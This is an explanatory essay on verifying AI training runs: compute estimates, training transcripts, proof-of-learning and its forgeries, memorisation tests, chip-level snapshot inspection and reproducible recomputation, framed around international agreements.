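# Verifying what a computing cluster trained, beyond how much compute it used

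## What a compute count shows and what it leaves out

Verifying AI training means checking what a cluster of computer chips did, and which AI model it produced, without having to trust whoever runs the cluster. Many proposals start from the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chips are the least intrusive thing to track, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little physical space. Someone who knows how many chips a cluster holds and how long they ran can estimate how much arithmetic they performed. That estimate puts a rough upper limit on what the cluster could have trained, but doesn't show what it actually trained.

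### How a model comes out of a cluster

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The program reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training typically starts with random weights and a dataset, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes, and adjusts the weights until the model does better at its task.

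Training changes the model's weights in small rounds called optimiser steps. In each step, the program runs the model on a batch of tokens (the forward pass), measures the error in its predictions, and works back through the model to find how each weight contributed to that error (the backward pass). It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented Swiss language model, illustrates the scale of training. Its developers trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. In their scaling tests on 4,096 chips, each batch held 16.8 million tokens. At that batch size, training on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 890,000 steps. The software saved a copy of the weights, called a weight snapshot, every 250 steps. The engineers chose that interval by balancing the few seconds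 a save takes against the few hours that usually pass between hardware failures. They saved the snapshots so they could restart after a crash, but a verifier can also use them to trace how the model developed.

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, which are chips built to multiply large tables of numbers quickly. A cluster joins thousands of accelerators with a fast network. Large models do not fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights, and a snapshot of one chip captures only that part.

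After training, the weights usually stay fixed while the model processes users' text. This stage, called inference, requires only the forward pass.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of the count is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. For a model with N weights and D training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at six FLOP per weight per token for training, and *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) calls this formula the common approximation. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, derives the six for one layer with n weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2n FLOP. The backward pass contains two calculations of the same size. One finds how the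 error depends on the layer's input, a result used in the preceding layer's backward pass, and the other finds how the error depends on the weights. Each adds 2n FLOP, for a total of 6n per token.

The 6ND formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this work at only about 2% of the total for one recent pretraining run. Some models send each token through only a fraction of their weights, and for these N should count just the active weights, as it does in the Beam report. For Apertus, 6ND gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close enough for most purposes to its developers' estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher.

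Take a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is just under the EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as cited in *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a smaller model.

The other half of the estimate concerns the cluster. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet adds that the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that exploits zeros in the tables, and that the speed without it is half as high. So the relevant peak is about 989 trillion. No large cluster sustains its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other; the fraction it does reach is its utilisation. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2.592 million seconds), the sum is

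10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 40% utilization figure is the weakest assumption in this estimate. It matches *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 38% to 43% on up to 16,000 H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56% on far smaller runs, with 128 H100s. The EngGPT2 and Beam teams both report about 21% in pretraining on other NVIDIA chips, and EngGPT2's utilization stayed well below 10% in the later adjustment phases. Dividing Apertus's FLOP estimate by the six million chip-hours its developers give for the main run implies roughly 32%. At 21%, the cluster in the calculation above would perform 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its month; at 56%, it would perform 1.4 × 10²⁵. An estimate based only on the number of chips and days is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, even if no one is cheating.

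At 40% utilisation, the cluster would finish training the 100-billion-weight model in a little over 26 days. It could instead have spent the month serving users or running a physics simulation, without training anything. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight per token, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), so the same 10²⁵ FLOP would run the finished model over about 50 trillion tokens, assuming equal utilisation.

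### Five claims that a count can blur together

The operator runs the cluster and makes claims about its use; many papers call it the prover. The verifier checks those claims without trusting the operator. The two might be a company and its regulator, or two states. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that the operator may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. That is a reasonable assumption to design for, because an operator that openly refuses inspection poses a political problem more than a technical one.

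In the worked example, the operator might make any of these claims:

| Claim | What the operator asserts |
|---|---|
| Amount | The cluster performed about 10²⁵ FLOP this month. |
| Kind of work | It was training a language model. |
| Provenance | This model came from this code, these settings and these 15 trillion tokens. |
| Completeness | Nothing else ran on the cluster. |
| Capability | The model cannot write working attacks on unknown software flaws. |

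*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying workloads, verifying workloads, verifying training data, proving how a model was learned, and evaluating models as separate problems. Baker and colleagues add the possibility of a hidden second cluster, which inspecting the first cannot rule out.

The amount of compute a cluster used does not establish what kind of work it did. According to *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Alps, the supercomputer on which the Swiss team trained Apertus, has 10,752 NVIDIA modules, each with an H100 processor. The Apertus run used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them for several months. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) used 8,192 processors on the same machine to simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land on a 1.25-kilometre grid. Their code spends more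 time moving data in and out of memory than calculating, so a direct count of operations might well distinguish the simulation from training, but an estimate based on the number of chips and days could not.

Even if the verifier establishes that the work was language-model training, the compute count doesn't show whether the developer filtered the data. Two developers can train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on everything they could collect and the other on a version with hazardous material removed. The formula gives the same compute for both runs, and the chips do the same kind of work. The resulting models can still differ in important ways. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering pretraining data builds in safeguards that resist later tampering. Shavit makes the more general point that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same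 hardware and differ at most in code and data.

Evidence of one model's provenance doesn't show what else the cluster did that month. The declared run in the example takes 9 × 10²⁴ of the cluster's 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining 1.25 × 10²⁴ or so is enough to train a second model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The operator could have done that without declaring it, and every statement about the declared model would still be true. An operator who reached 43% utilisation but declared 40% would have another 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP to use unobserved. Compute accounting is meant to close such gaps by matching a cluster's whole capacity to declared work or idle time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) approaches the same problem through a record of all the data that enter and leave the cluster.

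Even a complete and accurate account of the cluster would not show what the model can do. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues predict a model's loss, its average error in guessing the next token, fairly well. With the best choice of model size, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. But a 3% lower loss does not show whether the model has learned to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Shavit judged in 2023 that extrapolation from scaling laws could not reliably predict such abilities. A verifier who cares about them has to test the model. Baker and colleagues note that even a robustly verified limit on operations needs a separate analysis of whether it addresses the danger that prompted it.

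The five claims can be verified out of order, though. Anyone who has established a model's provenance can calculate its training compute with little extra work, because the architecture and data determine N and D. However, 6ND omits any compute that another model used to write the training text, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists hiding compute this way among the open problems. A tester can likewise measure a model's abilities without knowing how it was trained, but cannot tell from the tests whether the operator has a more capable model elsewhere.

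An operator who wants to cheat will look for the claim that is checked least reliably. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, so a very precise count of FLOP adds little if the operator can misdescribe the training data without risk of being caught.

### Commitments, and two ways for a check to fail

A commitment helps operators keep their weights and training data private, which are among their most valuable secrets, and helps verifiers detect whether operators rewrote records after learning what would be inspected. The operator runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes, and gives the verifier only that value. The same file always yields the same hash, any change to the file yields a different one, and for a sound function nobody knows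 a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Storing a short hash instead of the weights saves a lot of space, since a snapshot of 100 billion weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes. In Shavit's proposal, the chip itself hashes the slice of weights in its memory and stores the hash. The verifier later asks the operator for the slice, hashes it again and compares the two hashes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests storing a short hash in place of the weights. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that issues signed records of training jobs, lets a verifier detect later tampering by comparing files with the hashes recorded during training.

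The trainer has to commit to the whole course of the training before learning which parts will be checked. Otherwise, it could do those parts honestly and invent the rest. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for customers who pay someone else to train a model, the trainer makes this commitment before a random draw decides which stretches of the training a committee will replay.

A hash shows that a record has not changed since the operator committed to it, but not that the record is true, since an operator can commit to a fabricated record as easily as to an honest one. Checking the content requires a separate test, which can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

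When a verifier replays a stretch of training to check it, the replay can end in slightly different weights even if the operator was honest, because training does not reproduce perfectly. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, honest operators fail the check, and if it is too large, a dishonest operator can alter the run and still pass.

When a verifier replays a random sample of stretches from a training record, a larger sample catches more cheats but also accuses more honest operators, unless the test of each stretch improves. Suppose 1% of the stretches in a long record are false and the verifier replays 230. It has about a 90% chance of replaying at least one false stretch, so even with a flawless test it accepts the false record about one time in ten. If the test wrongly fails one honest stretch in a thousand, a completely honest operator has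 a 21% chance of failing at least once over 230 stretches. That is a serious rate of false accusation under a rule like OVIG's, which requires every sampled stretch to pass before the trainer gets paid.

The acceptable rate of either error depends on the consequences of a failed check. Shavit calculates his inspection numbers for a 90% chance of catching a violation, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might find sufficient. They also warn that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation, which is one reason they consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

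## Training transcripts and proofs of learning

A training transcript is the record that an operator offers to account for a trained model. It is the evidence for the claim of provenance. Shavit writes it as

T = {M, D, W}.

M is everything someone would need to repeat the run besides the data: the training code, the settings (or hyperparameters), the seed for the random number generator, and the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. D is the training data, divided into batches and listed in the order they were used, since a different order would produce different weights. W is a series of snapshots of all the weights, from the random starting values to the finished model. W must also include the running averages that many optimisers keep for each weight, because the next training step depends on them.

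W takes up a lot of space. With a snapshot every 250 steps, the Apertus run would produce about 3,560 snapshots, which would take up roughly 500 terabytes at two bytes per weight, not counting the optimiser's averages. An operator can save space by keeping fewer snapshots, but the stretches between them are then longer and, as the experiments below show, harder to check.

A verifier who has a true transcript can search the data for forbidden material, see what share of the steps used a particular training method, and test the final weights. The difficulty is establishing that the transcript is true and describes what the chips did.

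### From a chip to its transcript

Shavit's 2023 design starts with the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The firmware interrupts the work at random moments and copies the slice of weights in the chip's memory to storage that the operator controls. It then either keeps a hash of the slice in memory that no other software can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

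Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then save about 1,000 snapshots a day. Chips that train a model together have to wait for one another, so each snapshot may briefly delay the whole run, which is a reason to take no more than inspections require.

The operator keeps a transcript for every training run, including small ones, because the verifier can't tell the size of a run from a single slice of its weights. For each logged snapshot, the operator gives the verifier hashes of the transcript that is supposed to explain it.

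The verifier then picks chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. Inspectors can visit the data centre, or the operator can send the chips to a neutral site. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the hashes stored on it and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit includes this inspection because an operator with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signing mechanism, and most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip. The operator must then produce the matching transcript for each hash on an inspected chip. If it does not, the verifier treats this as evidence of a violation.

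The operator then loads the transcript onto a neutral cluster, which both sides trust and which has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns selected stretches of training, and compares the resulting weights with the slice that the chip logged. It reports to the verifier only whether the transcript passed. The cluster can also run programs that check whether the training obeyed the agreed rules, so the verifier never needs to see the data or the weights.

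All this depends on a complete register, which is why the design also tracks chips from the factory to their owners.

Shavit's design leaves several hard problems to solve. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs store in different regions of memory. It also has no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate. Until someone finds one, Shavit expects some chips will have to be exempt, so the guarantee covers only the chips the operator allows the verifier to monitor. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium, with one to five years of work remaining.

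### How many inspections are enough

Suppose that a fraction f of all logged snapshots comes from a hidden training run, and that the verifier draws s snapshots at random. Each draw misses the hidden run with probability 1 − f. If the draws are independent, all s of them miss with probability (1 − f)^s. The chance of hitting the hidden run at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If the hidden run accounts for 1% of snapshots and the verifier draws 300 at random, the chance of missing it every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, which leaves about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of its snapshots. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/f draws, where f is the run's share of snapshots, so a run behind 0.1% of snapshots would need about 3,000. The number of draws needed hardly depends on the total number of snapshots.

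The list of chips does have to be complete. If the operator trained the hidden model only on chips missing from the list, f is zero among the chips the verifier can draw, so no number of draws will detect it.

In practice the verifier samples chips, and a chip that took part in a hidden run is useful only if it saved a snapshot during that run. If chips save snapshots at random times, at an average rate of r per day, a chip that works on the run for t days saves at least one with probability 1 − e^(−rt). At an average of one snapshot every ten days, this probability is 95% over 30 days. Multiplying the probability by the share of chips in the run gives f in the formula.

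In the worked example, the operator of the 10,000-H100 cluster had enough spare capacity to train a second model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. At 40% utilisation, training this model would take about 35,000 chip-days. If the operator used 1,170 chips for the whole month, f would be about 11%, and the verifier would need 26 inspections for a 95% chance of finding a hidden snapshot. If the operator instead used the entire cluster for three and a half days, each chip would have only a 30% chance of having saved a hidden snapshot, but that chance would apply to all 10,000 chips, so nine inspections would be enough.

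This agrees with Shavit's theorem that spreading a run over more chips for less time never lowers the chance of detection. Using fewer chips for up to 100 times as long lowers it by less than 5%, if the verifier keeps inspecting throughout.

The number of inspections rises steeply when the hidden run is small and the stock of chips is large. Shavit calculates how many chips a verifier would have to inspect each year for a 90% chance of catching a run on H100s, if the operator spreads the run over a year:

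| Size of hidden run (FLOP) | Chips it needs for a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume that the chips run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the hidden run would need two and a half times as many chips, and the number of inspections would fall by about the same factor. However, the figures apply only to runs that use at least twice the compute threshold. A snapshot from before the threshold doesn't prove that the run crossed it, since the operator could have stopped there. The run therefore has to continue long enough past the threshold to leave evidence.

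Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021.

The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises a hidden snapshot on drawing it. An operator who has no transcript to show gets caught, but the operator could invent one. If the verifier identifies only half of the invented transcripts as false, the 300 draws in the first example give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. The inspection scheme therefore needs a reliable way to tell a true transcript from a false one.

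### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first protocol for this, but its purpose was to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it. The owner can do so because a thief has the final weights but not the training history that led to them.

The trainer saves the weights every k training steps and logs the settings at each step, which data went into each batch, and a hash of those data. The trainer then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. If the data are private, the hashes are enough at this stage, and the trainer hands over the data for particular steps when the verifier asks.

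The verifier first checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the trainer names, and can use a standard statistical test to do so. In experiments on two image-recognition tasks, only a little training made the weights fail this test, with a single step being enough on one task and seven steps needed on average on the other. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

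The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring snapshots and, for each pass through the data, reruns the stretches with the largest movements. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to produce large ones. To rerun a stretch, the verifier loads the earlier snapshot, trains on the logged batches for k steps and compares the result with the later snapshot. The stretch passes if the distance between the two sets of weights is at most a tolerance, δ. A verifier would have to adapt the selection rule for large language models, which are often trained for only about one pass through their data.

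The random differences between honest runs, which make this tolerance necessary, build up from step to step. Jia and colleagues measured this by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps. They divided each difference by the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. The result was about 0.001 when they repeated single steps. It rose to 0.955 when they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, which means the second model ended up almost as far from the first as an unrelated model would. Settings that make the software behave more predictably reduced the difference to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

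So the verifier has to check short stretches and set δ above the largest honest difference but well below the distance between unrelated models. In these experiments the gap between the two was wide, even with only one snapshot per pass through the data. The right δ depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the spacing of the snapshots, so the verifier has to determine it separately for each kind of run.

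Jia and colleagues also argued that forging a proof would require at least as much computation as honest training. Zhang and colleagues later refuted that claim, as did Fang and colleagues in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

Even if the claim had held, it would have been too weak for a treaty. A thief has little reason to forge a proof if doing so means spending as much as the owner did, but an operator who has trained a forbidden model may be willing to spend twice that to hide it. The operator also has the true transcript to work from.

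### Testing what a snapshot remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took up this harder case in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They look for a protocol that shows a verifier which data produced a model, even when the operator has more computing power than the original run used. Their most reliable test is still to rerun stretches of training, but this takes too much computation to do everywhere. They add a test that takes less computation, which a verifier can apply to every snapshot.

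Just after training on a passage, a language model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. To test a transcript, the verifier measures this advantage by subtracting the model's loss on the passage from its average loss on held-out text. If the transcript is accurate, this difference should peak at the first snapshot after the passage was used. An invented snapshot won't show the peak, because training on that passage didn't produce it.

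Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the snapshot immediately after the model trained on it. The peak also appeared when they went through the data twice, and vanished when they compared the snapshots with a false data order. They found the same pattern in public snapshots of Pythia, a family of models whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer at one billion weights than at 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. It seemed weaker towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

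They then built several kinds of false transcript. In one, they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later snapshots showed no trace of the data from before it. In another, they filled a gap with snapshots made by averaging two real ones. These looked normal on a plot of the model's loss but failed the memorisation test, even when the verifier checked only 1% of the data.

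The test can also give an upper bound on how much of the declared data the operator skipped. The verifier finds the tenth of held-out passages on which the model improved least between two snapshots, then counts the declared passages on which it improved as little. If the model had trained on none of the declared passages, about 10% of them should fall in that range. If only 2% do, the operator can have skipped at most about a fifth. In 20 repetitions with GPT-2, Choi and colleagues found that this estimate consistently separated honest segments from those in which they had left out as little as 5% of the data. A high estimate doesn't prove that data is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to rerun.

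Extra data are harder to catch, and for a treaty they are probably the more important case. A verifier cannot test whether a model remembers a passage that the operator never disclosed. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to single segments of the GPT-2 run, and the memorisation test did not detect either addition. Rerunning the segment did expose the addition, and the weights also changed unusually much in the affected segments. But the verifier has to choose the right segment to rerun. A few random choices will find data added throughout the run, but Choi and colleagues say their defences would miss a modest amount added in only a few segments.

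The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when the verifier samples 1% of the data, and the reruns require additional compute. For the 100-billion-weight model in the worked example, 1.3% is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. The neutral cluster would need a lot of computing power, and hardware similar enough to the operator's to repeat parts of the run.

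Choi and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The protocol does not detect small additions of data, so it can't rule out a hidden backdoor. It also misses small direct changes to the weights. An operator might combine several kinds of cheating so that each masks the signs of another, or misreport settings to disguise a large change. Choi and colleagues tested only language models, and none of their methods has a proof of security.

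### Recording a run while it happens

Three years on, no standard protocol exists. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) noted that nobody had fixed the weakness in schemes that rely on retraining, and Reuel and colleagues listed both the scale and the robustness of proof-of-learning as open problems. Some newer work uses a different kind of evidence. In *PoLO* (2025), the trainer embeds a chain of watermarks in the model that links the stages of training. A forger must either use about as much compute as an honest trainer or end up with a worse model. This helps establish who owns a model while keeping the data private, but a treaty verifier usually wants to know what the data were.

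Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address the problem of extra data by recording every optimiser step as it happens. Software running alongside the training program hashes each batch and the state of the optimiser. It also fingerprints the weights before and after the step by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed matrix, which reduces the table to far fewer columns, and hashing the result. Altering only a few weights changes the fingerprint, so an operator who wants to leave it unchanged has to alter many at once, which a replay of the step is more likely to reveal. The software replays a random selection of steps on the trainer's own chips and adds the results to a signed chain of records. The verifier checks the chain afterwards, which Liu and Sharma did using only one core of an ordinary processor.

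They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, recording slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. By replaying 1% of the steps, the system detected swapped, added and omitted data almost every time, provided the amounts were large enough that earlier research had found they could poison a model. In the same comparison, the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions.

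Under the sampling formula, software that replays each step with a probability of 1% has a 95% chance of replaying at least one of 300 false steps, but only a 10% chance of replaying at least one of ten. With batches as large as those of Apertus, even ten steps contain 168 million tokens. A higher replay rate raises the chance of catching a small number of false steps, but takes more time.

The recording software runs on the trainer's machine, which is a greater difficulty for use between states. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a cryptographic link between the recorder and the component that attests to it. Their fast version replaces this link with an obfuscated program, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge it, copy its code or modify it without breaking the record. That may be good enough for its intended use, a public leaderboard of research models. But a government that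 controls the machine can assign a team of specialists to the program, and Shavit didn't trust even signed firmware against such an opponent without physical inspection.

With *OPEN-1B* (2026), Gensyn released a model's data, code and every intermediate snapshot so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly. Few commercial operators would publish that much, but they might share it with a neutral cluster.

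### Could another transcript fit the same weights?

If every segment of a transcript passes when the verifier reruns it, the verifier knows that the declared data and settings can produce the declared weights, but not that the operator used them. Choi and colleagues call the missing property uniqueness. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which means that the snapshots could have come from the declared training.

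Shavit defines the full task as proof-of-training-transcript. A protocol for it must accept true transcripts with high probability and run within a reasonable time. It must also prevent anyone from forging, in less than a stated amount of time, a substantially different transcript that the verifier is likely to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise asks for proof that the transcript is "the only feasible one" that leads to the observed weights. Nobody has proved that any protocol meets Shavit's requirements efficiently enough to be useful.

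The word "feasible" matters because other transcripts that produce the same weights almost certainly exist. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes 1.6 × 10¹² bits to store. Even if each token adds only one bit, a text of 15 trillion tokens contains about nine times as many bits. There are therefore far more possible datasets than possible models, so different datasets must sometimes lead to the same weights. Hash functions have the same property, but people rely on the good ones because long efforts to find two files with the same hash have failed. Training has had much less of this scrutiny, and researchers broke the first proof-of-learning scheme within two years.

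Shavit points out that even a single slice of weights has too many possible values for anyone to match it by accident, but a cheating operator would be searching for a match on purpose. The forger would also need to match only the part of the model that the chip logged, and might invent the rest. Shavit argues that this is probably as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model, but offers the argument as an intuition.

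A verifier can make a false transcript harder to find by limiting the operator's choices in advance. Choi and colleagues hash all the training data together with a short random number that the operator picks, and use the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data then changes the entire order. If the snapshots fit the declared order much better than a random one, the operator can't simply swap in another dataset and keep the snapshots. Shavit suggests that the chip also log a commitment to the data and settings before training starts, when the operator can't yet know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will save them. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, so that a forger doesn't know every test a false transcript must pass.

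These measures are sensible and might well deter a cautious operator, but they fall short of a proof. The seed scheme relies on an idealised hash function and on there being no data that would steer training in a chosen direction from almost any starting point. Choi and colleagues know of no way to construct such data, but they don't show that it is impossible. Liu and Sharma's main security theorem limits the chance that a record with false steps will pass. It doesn't rule out a second dataset that leads to the same weights through honest training, because that record would contain no false steps.

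The operator also can't commit to data in advance if the data don't exist yet. When new data arrive in large blocks, the operator can compute a new seed for each block. In reinforcement learning, though, the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the training data depend on weights that training hasn't produced yet. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the advance commitment to it. Liu and Sharma's recorder can hash each batch as it appears, but their main experiments cover only pretraining. An operator could therefore have good evidence of how a model was pretrained but much weaker evidence of the reinforcement learning that followed.

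## Recomputing parts of a training run

The most direct way to test a transcript is to rerun parts of the training, as both Shavit's design and proof-of-learning do. After the operator commits to the transcript, the verifier randomly picks segments that each run from one snapshot to the next, and a trusted machine repeats them.

Ordinary training software doesn't reproduce exactly the same weights every time, and much of the research on recomputation tries to make it do so. If honest reruns always produced identical weights, the trusted machine could hash its result and the verifier could compare that hash with the operator's. The verifier wouldn't have to allow for any differences, so a dishonest operator would have no margin to exploit.

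### Why honest reruns differ

A computer stores a 32-bit floating-point number to 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, this leaves a gap of 8 between one number it can store and the next. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million again, and the order of a calculation can change its result:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Training consists largely of long sums, and a chip splits each sum among many small processing units that work in parallel. The split depends on the kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the chip. Software libraries offer several kernels for the same operation, so a new software version or a different batch size can change the kernel and with it the order of addition. Chip types also differ in their number of processing units and amount of fast memory, so an A100 and an H100 divide the same operation differently.

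The chips in a cluster also have to combine their results over the network, in an order that depends on how many chips there are and how the software links them. In some kernels, processing units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so small delays in reaching memory can change the result from one run to the next, even on the same chip.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, tested how much of this nondeterminism a user can control. They fixed the software version and the random seed and switched on the settings that make operations repeatable. Repeated runs on one type of chip then gave identical results, but runs on different types still produced different models. A verifier with the same chips, software and cluster layout as the operator might therefore be able to repeat a segment exactly. Liu and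 Sharma's recorder instead replays steps on the trainer's own chips. A government checking a rival may not have matching chips, or may not trust the rival's chips.

The verifier could instead accept small differences, as proof-of-learning does. Jia and colleagues measured a single-step difference of about a thousandth of the distance between unrelated models. If the verifier tolerates that much, a dishonest operator could deviate by that much on every step. Honest errors partly cancel out, but the operator could choose deviations that all push the weights in the same direction. In principle, a thousand such steps could add up to the distance between unrelated models. Srivastava and colleagues cite published forgeries of proof-of-learning as a reason to eliminate the differences.

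### Recording how the operator rounded

One method lets each chip add numbers in its own order and removes the resulting differences by rounding. In the scenario it addresses, a client who has paid a company to train a model becomes suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat the whole training on other chips. The trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits. The chips' results differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding nearly always makes them identical.

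Rounding can give the trainer and auditor different results when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example that rounds to whole numbers, if the trainer's chip calculates 1.5000001 and the auditor's calculates 1.4999999, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 1. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

The auditor can't always copy the trainer's rounding direction. If the trainer calculates 1.9999999 and the auditor 2.0000001, the trainer rounds up to 2, but an auditor who also rounded up would get 3. The trainer logs a direction only if the value differs from its rounded value by more than a set threshold, and otherwise logs an instruction to ignore the entry. For the usual operations in a neural network, a threshold of just over a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers was enough.

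Srivastava and colleagues tried this on two models. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on 50,000 images, and fine-tuned GPT-2, which had 117 million weights by their count, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA chip, and every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. When they rounded without the log, the models still drifted apart.

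With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The size of the log is a bigger problem. After compression, each step added 91 to 96 megabytes for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 megabytes for GPT-2. At 64 images per step, 100 passes through the images take about 78,000 steps, so the full ResNet-50 log would take up more than 7 terabytes, while the model's weights take up 92 megabytes. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, the log for a run on 15 trillion tokens would exceed 500 petabytes, and a larger model's log would be bigger still because its layers have more outputs.

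The auditor needed almost none of this log, using at most about 25 corrections per step, or roughly one for every 10 to 50 million logged values. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits or fewer, the auditor needed no corrections on these tasks, although training took longer. Reliably predicting which values will need correction would make the log far smaller, but the paper leaves this to future work.

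A trainer who knows which chip the auditor uses could also abuse the log. The trainer can choose whether to round a value up or down when it is close enough to halfway, and n such choices let it pick among 2ⁿ slightly different models. All of these models follow the declared data and settings, so the trainer can't use this method to plant an arbitrary backdoor. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk small but say it needs more study.

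If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the two must find the first segment of training on which they disagree. Both keep hashes of their snapshots in a Merkle tree, which hashes them together in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains at the top. If the top hashes differ, the auditor follows the mismatch down the tree to that segment. This takes 12 comparisons for about 3,560 snapshots, as in the Apertus run. A judge with little computing power can then examine just that segment.

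### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

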